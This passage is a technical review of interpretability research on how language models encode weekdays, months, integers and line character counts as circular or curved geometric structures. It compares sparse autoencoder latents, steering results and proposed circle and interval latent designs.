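3. Plot the rebuilt vectors along their principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which they vary most.

They inspected about 500 clusters by eye. One showed the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. For weekdays and months, the circle appeared in the second and third components, while the first component measured intensity.

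Engels and colleagues also ranked all 1,000 clusters automatically, using their separability and mixture indices. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With a different way of combining the two indices, months fell to 105th, so someone reading only the top of that list would have missed them.

For Mistral 7B, a larger model, Engels and colleagues trained their own SAEs with 65,536 latents each. They linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by direction, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. They found weekdays and months again, but no other feature that was clearly multidimensional. They could not tell whether such features are rare or the method misses most of them.

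In the Mistral clusters, but not the GPT-2 clusters, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and the names of seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. Otherwise, the days and months formed tight groups with nothing between them.

### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining each starting day with each duration from one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and the month version has 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the days or months.

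| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 arranges the days and months in circles but does no better than guessing when asked to calculate with them, so a network can have the circles without being able to do the calculations.

Engels and colleagues then changed the representation of the starting day inside Mistral and Llama. They fitted a linear map from the five main components of the activation vectors to a point on a circle, one point per day. They moved the vector to the point for a different day and replaced the rest of it with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models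 copy the starting day to the last token.

This is good evidence that the circle carries enough information to determine the answer. Shi and colleagues point out that such a test shows only that the circle is sufficient when the rest of the layer is removed, not that the model computes with it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a language model that reasons about months and days with the same machinery it uses to add numbers, so the calendar circle may store the day without being where the addition happens.

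Engels and colleagues also tested steering with the plane from the SAE's weekday cluster of flat latents at layer 8 of Mistral, instead of a circle fitted to the arithmetic prompts. They measured success by the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a more negative number is better. The SAE's plane reached $-2.01$, against $-2.58$ for the fitted circle. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE's plane still reached $-2.32$, while the fitted circle reached only 0.029. A dictionary trained on ordinary text can therefore provide a plane that works for steering. A two-dimensional block or a one-harmonic circle latent would have to learn the same plane.

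They also tried points across the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from the center of up to twice the circle's radius. The angle determined Mistral's answer. This is consistent with a latent that represents position separately from strength, but also with a plane divided into seven wedges, one for each day.

#### How a circle could arise without any arithmetic

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict which words had already appeared in a text. The months formed an ordered circle, although the task involves no calendar arithmetic. The proposed cause is compression, which gives words that occur in similar contexts overlapping directions when the network has too few dimensions to keep them separate. Shi and colleagues describe a related construction in which squeezing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions produces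 a similar circle. Under this explanation, the months could be twelve one-dimensional features, and the circle could be a side effect of how the network packs them.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues studied the points between the days of the week on a curve. They used layer 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The curve is the closed spline described earlier, which passes through the average activation vector for each correct answer.

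They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they took the probabilities of the seven day names, plus one entry for all other words, and measured how far two such lists $p$ and $q$ are apart with the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \sqrt{1-\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}} .$$

Suppose the model gives 80% to its answer and 10% to each neighbouring day. The distance is then 0.66 between answers one day apart, 0.95 between answers two days apart and 1 between answers three days apart. The circle in the outputs comes from the small probabilities on neighbouring days. If the model gave 100% to its answer, all seven answers would be equally far apart.

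Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activation vectors had lower correlations, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the activation vector with each of 50 points between one day and another, along either the spline or a straight line. Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the spline, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives an example in which the straight path from Monday to Friday produces words that are not days. Averaged along the path, the distance from the outputs to the output curve was 0.34 with spline steering and 0.93 with straight steering. For months, the figures were 0.36 and 1.09. The distance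 used is $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is closely related to the Hellinger distance.

They also searched for activation vectors that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The paths they found resembled the activation spline, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines.

These results show that the curved route is better for steering at layer 28. They are weaker evidence about the space between the days, because the output curve is a spline through seven averages. Between those averages, it shows what a smooth path would look like, and the model may never produce such outputs on its own. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, the steered model splits its probability between the two names, which describes uncertainty about which day it is rather than midnight, the point in time between them.

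### Seven states arranged in a circle

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested directly whether the space between weekdays is meaningful. They built the same kind of closed spline through seven weekday averages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. Most of their results come from Llama.

#### Sensitivity between the days

Their main prompts were 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each used with all seven days. They moved the weekday token's activation vector around the spline at layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, at layer 28. The response came in steps, changing little near each weekday and a lot between weekdays for the same movement along the curve.

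Gupta and colleagues then measured this sensitivity at points on and around the spline by calculating the Jacobian, a table of how much each number at layer 28 changes when each number at layer 2 changes slightly. Earlier work had found that vectors a model actually produces tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. In Llama, sensitivity was low in seven areas, one at each weekday, which stretched inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel.

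The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the weekday averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

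The contrast is large only along the curve, which is strong evidence that Llama and Mistral push a position between two days towards one or the other. The claim that in-between vectors lie off the plateaus depends more on the last row, where the contrast is 12% in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies vectors that a model produces.

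A simpler explanation would be that the outputs respond in seven steps because there are seven names for the days. Removing the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output calculation made the steps smaller but did not eliminate them. The words whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names.

#### Time of day

If the circle represents continuous time, a late hour on Monday should lie towards Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had seen this in Mistral at layer 30, where "very early" moved each day towards the previous one and "very late" moved it towards the next. They plotted the shift but did not test whether the model uses it.

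Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and found a shift in the same direction. The shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the angle represented clock time, a mention of 11 pm should lie about 24° past a mention of noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

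They also tested whether the small shift matters. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they calculated the expected hour from the model's predictions. Moving the weekday along the circle, up to halfway to its neighbour, changed this hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction that separates late from early mentions, with the part along the circle removed, moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is the most convincing result in the study, because it compares changes of equal size and measures their effect on the model's predictions.

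#### Uncertainty

Points between days could also represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between two days. They read the activation vector at the final full stop.

As the sentence became less certain, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. When the sentence favoured both days equally, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when it was definite. When the preference changed to the other day, most vectors switched to that day's line. Five other ways of wording the doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, the two lines were too close together to tell switching from gradual movement.

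The groups may also be loose. For days two apart, the vectors were about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke. Angles spread evenly around the circle would average 0.25 days from the nearest of seven spokes, so if the 0.2-day figure was calculated the same way, the angle alone is weak evidence for distinct states.

#### Ordinary text

The last test used 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. In the weekday plane, mentions of the same day were widely scattered. They typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their average, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

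Gupta and colleagues tested whether the scatter came from context moving mentions around the circle. They replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven clusters, so context had mostly shifted the whole circle across the plane without rotating it.

The scatter matters because a circle latent's position is the angle in the plane. If the scatter is equally wide in every direction and the days are evenly spaced, a scatter of 0.65 radii would put about a third of mentions closer to another day's angle than to their own. At 0.23 radii, fewer than 1% would be. A circle latent would therefore need other latents to account for the context for its position to be reliable. It would also be active mainly on the weekday word, because the circle shrinks to about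 a tenth of its size at later tokens.

### Where the two studies of the curve disagree

The two sets of steering results look contradictory, but the researchers changed the vectors at different places.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompts | weekday arithmetic | sentences that mention a day |
| Token they changed | the last one, just before the answer | the weekday |
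| Layer, of 32 in Llama | 28 | 2 |
| Response along the curve | smooth | in steps |

Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the arithmetic prompts. Changing the weekday token at layer 2 again gave a stepped response, and changing the last token at layer 28 gave a smooth one. The measurements therefore agree. At layer 28, the vector is close to the model's answer, so a position between two days almost directly sets how the model splits probability between them. At layer 2, the vector represents the day in the question, and many later layers can move it towards one day or the other.

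Wurgaft and colleagues take the match between the two curves as a sign that the activation curve is a core part of the model's representation, but Gupta and colleagues conclude that the stretches between weekdays do not correspond to meaningful values. For weekdays, the second conclusion has better support, since clock times, doubt and ordinary text did not fill the gaps. The order of the days and the advantage of steering along the curve at layer 28 are not in dispute.

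The test could not have found "weekend", which Engels and colleagues saw between Saturday and Sunday, because every FineWeb excerpt ended in the name of a day. Gupta and colleagues also left out the months. Months are a better candidate for a continuous circle because dates such as 20 March fall between their names, and the supervised scaling study discussed earlier found that a circle fits the 365 dates of the year best.

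### An attempt with pairs of latents

Following the work on clusters, three researchers tried building the grouping into training in the summer of 2024. They tested this on synthetic circles and on layer 7 of GPT-2, and later described the results as mostly negative in a forum post that has not been peer reviewed.

Their group SAE had ordinary non-negative latents arranged in pairs. The penalty for a pair with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ was $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}$, which is less than $a_1+a_2$ when both latents are active. Two latents that often fire together therefore receive a smaller penalty if they belong to the same pair.

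The synthetic data had 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, and each data point contained 16 of them on average. At first, the two latents in a pair learned the same direction. An extra penalty fixed that, but several pairs still shared each circle, which the researchers never solved. Some sharing was unavoidable because a circle needs at least three non-negative latents and therefore two pairs, a limit that subspace latents don't have.

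In GPT-2, they collected sentences ending in the name of a month and took the 25 latents most active on them from each of two SAEs, the group SAE and an ordinary one. Each set of 25 reproduced a circle of months. Most latents in the ordinary SAE were active on a single month, while many in the group SAE were active on several neighbouring months. About half of the 25 latents from the group SAE had their partner in the same set. Both SAEs still needed many latents for the weekday and month planes.

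The grouping thus had some effect but did not produce one unit per calendar feature. The post reports slightly better reconstruction than an ordinary ReLU SAE at equal sparsity, but no gain for a Top-K version. It also says there is no good measure of success, since a group of related latents may be one multidimensional feature or several correlated ones.

### One week described in three ways

Seven flat latents, one two-dimensional block or one circle latent can represent the same weekday vectors. The table compares calculated values for the three options on the idealised week, which has seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The circle latent has one harmonic and no constant term.

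| | Seven flat latents | One two-dimensional block | One circle latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places used in the dictionary | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Active units for "Monday" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers sent for "Monday" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Decoder numbers | 28,672 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Error on the seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday and Monday | two latents whose directions have cosine 0.62 | two outputs 51° apart | positions 0.857 and 0, which are 0.143 apart |
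| Halfway from Monday to Tuesday | both latents active at 0.555 | (0.901, 0.434) | strength 1, position 0.071 |

The flat latents use fewer numbers, but the choice of latent also carries information. Identifying one of seven latents takes 2.8 bits, and specifying a position precisely enough to separate seven days takes about the same. For a feature with only seven values, the circle latent's advantage is a smaller dictionary.

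Even that saving shrinks if the model's curve for the week spans more than two dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicts that word representations for such features contain several harmonics at once, with the lowest-frequency ones in the largest principal components, and confirms the predicted curves in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. A two-dimensional block would miss part of such a curve. A circle latent with enough harmonics to pass through the averages for all seven days would have as many decoder parameters as seven flat latents, and reconstruction error could not distinguish the two.

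#### Sunday next to Monday

With flat latents, the code for a token gives a day and a strength but does not show that Sunday is next to Monday. That information is only in the decoder, where the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, compared with $-0.22$ for days two apart and $-0.90$ for days three apart. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that giving someone a decoder matrix explains no more than giving them the network's weights, so a list of seven latents does not explain the order of the days.

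The block does better, because the angle between its outputs for two days shows how close they are. The circle latent gives the order of the days directly, as positions on the circle. But the designer chose the circle, so training determined only which days are neighbours, not whether the week forms a closed loop.

#### Between two days

A point halfway along the arc from Monday to Tuesday needs two flat latents, each at strength 0.555, which a reader would probably take as a mixture of two days. The block and the circle latent both reproduce the point exactly. The experiments on Llama suggest that it would usually be wrong to interpret the circle latent's output as a time between the two days, though that is the natural interpretation.

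All three can fail to distinguish a mixture of days from a single day. The average of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors is exactly Tuesday's vector at strength 0.62, so the circle latent would represent this mixture as a fairly strong Tuesday. The block would give the same output for the mixture as for Tuesday at that strength. Flat latents would probably fail too, because one active Tuesday latent has a lower sparsity penalty than Monday and Wednesday together. With a second harmonic of weight 0.5, the mixture no longer matches any day, and a circle latent's best approximation would miss 36% of the mixture's squared length. Higher harmonics can therefore help separate real positions from mixtures, provided the dictionary learns them.

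Less certain mentions of a day lay closer to the centre at nearly the same angle. This fits a circle latent whose strength measures confidence and whose position gives the day. It would also fit seven flat latents, with the strength of one latent falling as the sentence became less certain.

### The comparison nobody has run

The missing experiment is to train three dictionaries on the same activation vectors from ordinary text, one with flat latents, one with two-dimensional blocks and one with circle latents, each using the same number of values per token. Llama-3.1-8B is a sensible choice because the steering experiments at layers 2 and 28 were already done on it. Several runs from different starting points would show whether one unit reliably covers all seven days or whether training splits the week, as it did with paired latents.

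Reconstruction error on weekday tokens would not be enough to judge the result. The more useful measurements are:

- where the circle latent puts words it should place between the named values, such as "weekend", "winter" and dates in the middle of a month;
- how often its position gives the wrong day in ordinary text, where context shifts the whole circle;
- whether changing only its position at layer 2 changes the model's answers, and whether they change smoothly or in steps.

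If the positions for weekdays form seven tight clusters and steering changes the model's answers in steps, a circle latent would be a compact way to store seven states and their order. If mid-month dates fill the gaps between the months and steering within those gaps shifts the model's answers by days, the position would carry information that twelve flat latents lack. Results could easily differ between weekdays and months, so months would need their own test.

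## Numbers, years and character counts

Unlike a weekday, an integer has a place in more than one cycle. The number 17, for example, is odd, ends in 7 and lies near the low end of the range from 0 to 99. Language models seem to represent these properties at the same time, with a separate circle for each cycle, which makes it harder to say what shape a coordinate latent for numbers should have.

### Several circles and a rising line

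In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on every integer from 0 to 360. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, to the activation vectors after the first layer and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The largest principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

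For the numbers from 0 to 99, they combined the two findings in one formula. Apart from a constant offset, it reads

$$x(n) \approx n\,w + \sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}} \Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\,v_T + \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\,u_T\Big).$$

This is a decoder curve with position $n$ and nine basis functions, of which only eight matter because $\sin \pi n$ is zero at every integer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to known numbers, without an encoder or a dictionary. They included the period of 100 partly because people count in base 10, and the peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. The fit alone is therefore weak evidence for exactly these four periods.

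The stronger evidence comes from interventions. The researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation vector with the fitted vector for the right number, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. The table shows this rise for four kinds of replacement in GPT-J, each at its best layer, as a percentage of the rise that the true vector produces.

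| Task | Circles and line | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| Subtracting 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| Dividing by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |

For addition, the fitted curve beats principal components with the same number of dimensions. The line adds little to the circles, probably because the period-100 sine already overlaps with it. For division and multiplication, the principal components do better, so the vectors must contain something useful that the curve leaves out.

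Nine functions could overfit, but the curve still worked on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out of the fit, and it stopped working when they shuffled the numbers. They also fitted a curve without the numbers ending in 3, and those numbers landed roughly in their proper places. They found similar curves in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

#### Why one period is not enough

A line or a single large circle would put the numbers in order, but precision is a problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Adding numbers along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. An $R^2$ of 0.997 over this range leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number and 2.2 per sum. If the errors are Gaussian, a sum lands within half a unit of the right answer only 18% of the time.

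Circles with short periods solve this problem. Suppose both circles have strength 5 and the noise is 0.5, as before. Neighbouring integers are 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle, so the integer nearest the noisy point is correct about a quarter of the time. They are 36° apart on the period-10 circle, which gives the wrong last digit only 0.2% of the time. Once the last digit is known, the remaining candidates on the period-100 circle are also 36° apart, so the two circles together identify the number about 99.6% of the time.

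Parity helps when the signal is weaker. At strength 2, the period-10 circle alone gives the wrong last digit 22% of the time. If a period-2 component first determines whether the number is odd or even, the error falls to about 2%.

### The addition module in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same kind of circles. They tested it on sums such as "6+8=" and questions such as "What month is six months after August?". For each quantity in a prompt, they trained a small subspace so that copying its contents from one prompt to another would change the answer to match. In the month, weekday and hour questions, swapping either input at the last token worked until just before the MLP of layer 18, a block of about 14,000 neurons that processes each token separately. After this block, swapping the answer's subspace worked, but swapping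 the inputs' subspaces mostly failed.

Copying this answer from the August question into an addition prompt made Llama output 14, because August is month 8. Across all month questions, Llama output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. In the other direction, copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question produced February. Llama thus seems to add ordinary numbers first and then convert the sum to a month. A circle of months appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

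Feucht and colleagues then trained linear readouts on addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period from 1 to 150. The readouts worked for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal was strong around 50 and 100 but spread over neighbouring periods. The same readouts traced the same circles on questions about months, weekdays and hours, although those have periods of 12, 7 and 24. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a personal project page, reports independently reproducing the six readouts.

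Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 carry out most of this computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which responds with one of the six periods and writes into the plane of that period. The planes are almost perpendicular. Two neurons handle parity, and without them probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as the calculation above suggests.

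The neurons also show how a network could add two angles. The identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y$ requires multiplying a readout of one number by a readout of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that GPT-J uses this identity but could not isolate the computation. Each neuron in Llama's MLP multiplies two readouts, and in 17 of the 28 neurons, one readout responds mainly to the starting hour and the other to the number of hours added. This fits the identity but does not prove that Llama uses it.

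The steering results are weaker. Feucht and colleagues set the circles to the angles of a chosen sum, and on average Llama's answers followed that sum. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the effect varied a lot between prompts. For weekdays, the copying experiments fitted best with Monday counted as 5, while the steering experiments fitted best with Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues could not fully explain this.

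For plain addition, the subspaces for the two inputs gave the right answer only 62% and 64% of the time, compared with at least 93% in the other tasks. The two numbers may therefore share some dimensions. If they lay on the same circle, a circle latent, which has a single position, would output one angle between them, and neither number could be read from it.

Circles may not be the best description of every sum either. *The Shape of Addition* studies sums of more than two numbers and describes representations anchored by digits and shifted by a continuous carry.

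### One integer sets every angle

A torus latent combines several circles and assumes that the positions on them vary independently, but here one integer determines all of them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle. As $n$ increases, all four angles advance together, so the numbers lie on a single curve that winds round the torus. This curve would close after 100 steps, but the rising line keeps it from ever closing.

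Periods 2 and 5 show why this is easy to miss. Each cell of the grid below contains the number from 0 to 9 with those two remainders:

| | $n$ mod 5 = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ mod 2 = 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| $n$ mod 2 = 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Every cell of the grid is full, as the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees whenever two periods have no common factor. The ten numbers also lie on one winding curve, so we cannot tell from the integers whether the network has a curve or a torus. Only values such as 2.5 could distinguish the two, and the curve places them between the cells.

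If all ten numbers are equally common, the two remainders are also statistically independent. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, the pair is then separable, so it counts as two features rather than one. Round numbers are more common in real text, so the independence would only be approximate.

When periods share a factor, some cells stay empty. The last digit of a number determines its remainder after division by 5, so the numbers fill only 10 of the 50 cells for periods 5 and 10. The numbers from 0 to 99 fill 100 of the 10,000 cells for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they would fill 100 of the 10 million cells on a torus with all six of Llama's periods.

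### Three designs for the same numbers

The table compares three ways to represent the numbers 0 to 99 with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100: an interval latent with a very flexible curve, a set of four circle latents, and a torus latent with four positions. The figures are calculated, assuming one harmonic per circle and 4,096 dimensions. They leave out the rising line, for which the circle and torus designs would need an extra flat latent.

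| | One interval latent | Four circle latents | One torus latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per number | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Numbers sent | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Basis functions | 100 | 8 | 81 |
| Decoder numbers | 409,600 | 32,768 | 331,776 |
| Easy to read | size | parity and last digit | parity and last digit |
| Wasted | flexibility, which fits anything | repeated strengths, extra active units | 99% of the torus |

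The interval latent is the easiest to interpret, because its position is the number itself. But parity changes between every two neighbouring integers, and a cubic spline needs at least 100 basis functions to follow that from 0 to 99. As with the seven weekdays, such a curve can fit any 100 vectors, so a good fit is not evidence for the curve. A smoothness penalty would remove the ripples, but it would also shrink the short-period components. On a closed curve, a penalty that shrinks the period-100 circle by 0.01% shrinks the period-10 circle by half, the period-5 circle by 94% and the parity component by 99.8%.

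A wiggly curve also makes the position hard to find. If the four circles are equally large, the vectors for 17 and 27 have a cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.28 for 17 and 18. An encoder that searches along the curve could easily return a position that is off by ten. Similarly, more than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. A designer who knew the periods could limit the interval latent to the nine functions of Kantamneni and Tegmark. This would avoid the excess flexibility but not the false matches.

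Four circle latents give the remainders directly, but representing one integer this way takes four active units and four strengths. Nothing in the dictionary links the four latents, and recovering the integer requires combining their positions.

The torus latent keeps the remainders in one unit, but most of its 81 basis functions are products of functions of different positions, and only 30 of the 81 are distinct on the integers from 0 to 99. In the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, each circle contributes separately, without products, and this works well for addition. The nearly perpendicular planes in Llama also suggest that the circles contribute separately.

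Separate circles therefore match the measurements best. This only modestly favors coordinate latents, because a two-dimensional block could represent each circle equally well. Two flat latents are enough for the parity circle, because all its integers lie at two opposite points.

### Years as digits and decades

Flat latents already split numbers in a similar way. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most relevant latents of each of their Llama SAEs for a range of years. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A last-digit latent covers ten separate places along the curve of years, so it is not a tile in the usual sense.

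This code covers a century with 20 latents, ten for the last digit and ten for the decade, whereas one latent per year would take 100. Two of the 20 are active for each year. If a model represented years by the four circles above, with equal radii, the 20 latents would leave only 0.8% of the variance unexplained, because the last digit determines the position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and the position on the period-100 circle changes little within a decade.

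The last-digit latents may have a simpler explanation. Llama has single tokens only for numbers up to 999, so it splits a year into at least two tokens. If the last token is the final digit, a latent that appears to follow the years may only detect the token "7". Checking the same latents on other numbers that end in 7 would help distinguish the two explanations.

For a coordinate latent, the split suggests an interval latent for the slow movement through the century and a circle latent, or ten flat latents, for the last digit. A single smooth interval latent could put the years in the right order, as the curve Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2 does, but still fail to capture the last digit.

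### Counting characters in a line

The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better match for an interval latent. Counts have a first and a last value, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the curve ripples through about six dimensions. They also studied how a dictionary of 10 million flat latents represents the curve. Ten latents changed smoothly with the count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and two latents are active for most counts.

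The ten latents together closely reproduce the average activation vectors for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions because neighbouring latents mix along straight lines. A cubic spline would be smooth there. A spline with seven pieces has ten basis functions, so an interval latent would need as many decoder numbers as the ten flat latents. It would take one place in the dictionary instead of ten, and a reader would get one position instead of two partial activations. If the widening ranges mean that the curve moves more slowly at high counts, equal steps in position would cover more characters there, and someone would have to convert positions to counts.

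Gurnee and colleagues showed that the model uses the subspace containing the curve. Removing it had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, where the true count was 42, they replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and changing only the six dimensions of the subspace was enough. These results are evidence that the model uses the averages along the curve as well as the subspace, but they don't cover points between whole counts, which have no meaning here.

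#### The cost of a fragmented description

Before studying the geometry, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation as a graph of flat latents that excite or inhibit one another. The graph showed that the model estimates the current count and the line width, compares them to find how many characters remain, and checks whether the next word fits. But the graph had many pieces, which they call "a kind of complexity tax on the interpretation".

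If the line width also had ten latents, a full account of the comparison could need up to 100 pairwise interactions. Using a position on each curve instead, the comparison takes one subtraction. In the study's similarly short geometric account, attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset.

Gurnee and colleagues could draw the curve that gives the shorter description because they knew the variable and could label every token with it. They say that this takes a lot of researcher time and may not work for concepts that are hard to parametrise. They hope for methods that find such structures without labels. A coordinate latent is one candidate, but they did not train one. Their ten flat latents learned the count without labels, even if the researchers needed labels to recognise it.

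### What a test on numbers would measure

None of these studies trained a coordinate latent. A test would train a dictionary with flat, circle and interval latents on ordinary text, then collect each latent's position $t_n$ for the numbers 0 to 99. To find out which cycle a circle latent follows, one can compute

$$C(k) = \Big|\tfrac{1}{100}\sum_{n=0}^{99} e^{2\pi i (t_n - kn/100)}\Big|, \qquad k = 1,\dots,99 .$$

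A value near 1 at $k=10$ means the latent follows the last digit, while $k=1$, 20 and 50 correspond to periods of 100, 5 and 2. Values of $k$ above 50 correspond to the same cycles in reverse. For random positions, the largest of the 99 values would be about 0.23, so a real match should be well above that.

Numbers from 100 upwards would be a useful second sample because of the jump in GPT-J. A latent for the last digit might continue as before, but an interval latent for size would probably have to stop or be replaced by another. Steering should keep the latent at its normal strength and change only its position. If the answer changed only at ten times the normal strength, as with the readouts in Llama, the position would be a useful label but would not give full control over the computation.

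Character counts would make the cleaner first experiment, because they are expected to lie on one open curve, and an interval latent is much easier to tell from a block in six dimensions than in a plane. The main question is whether one latent covers all counts from 1 to 150 or training again leaves a family of ten. The latent's error can be compared with that of the classifiers Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count after layer 1, which were off by about 5 characters. Its reconstruction can be compared with that of the ten flat latents. Moving its position from 42 to another count should change the line breaks as much as replacing the six-dimensional average did.
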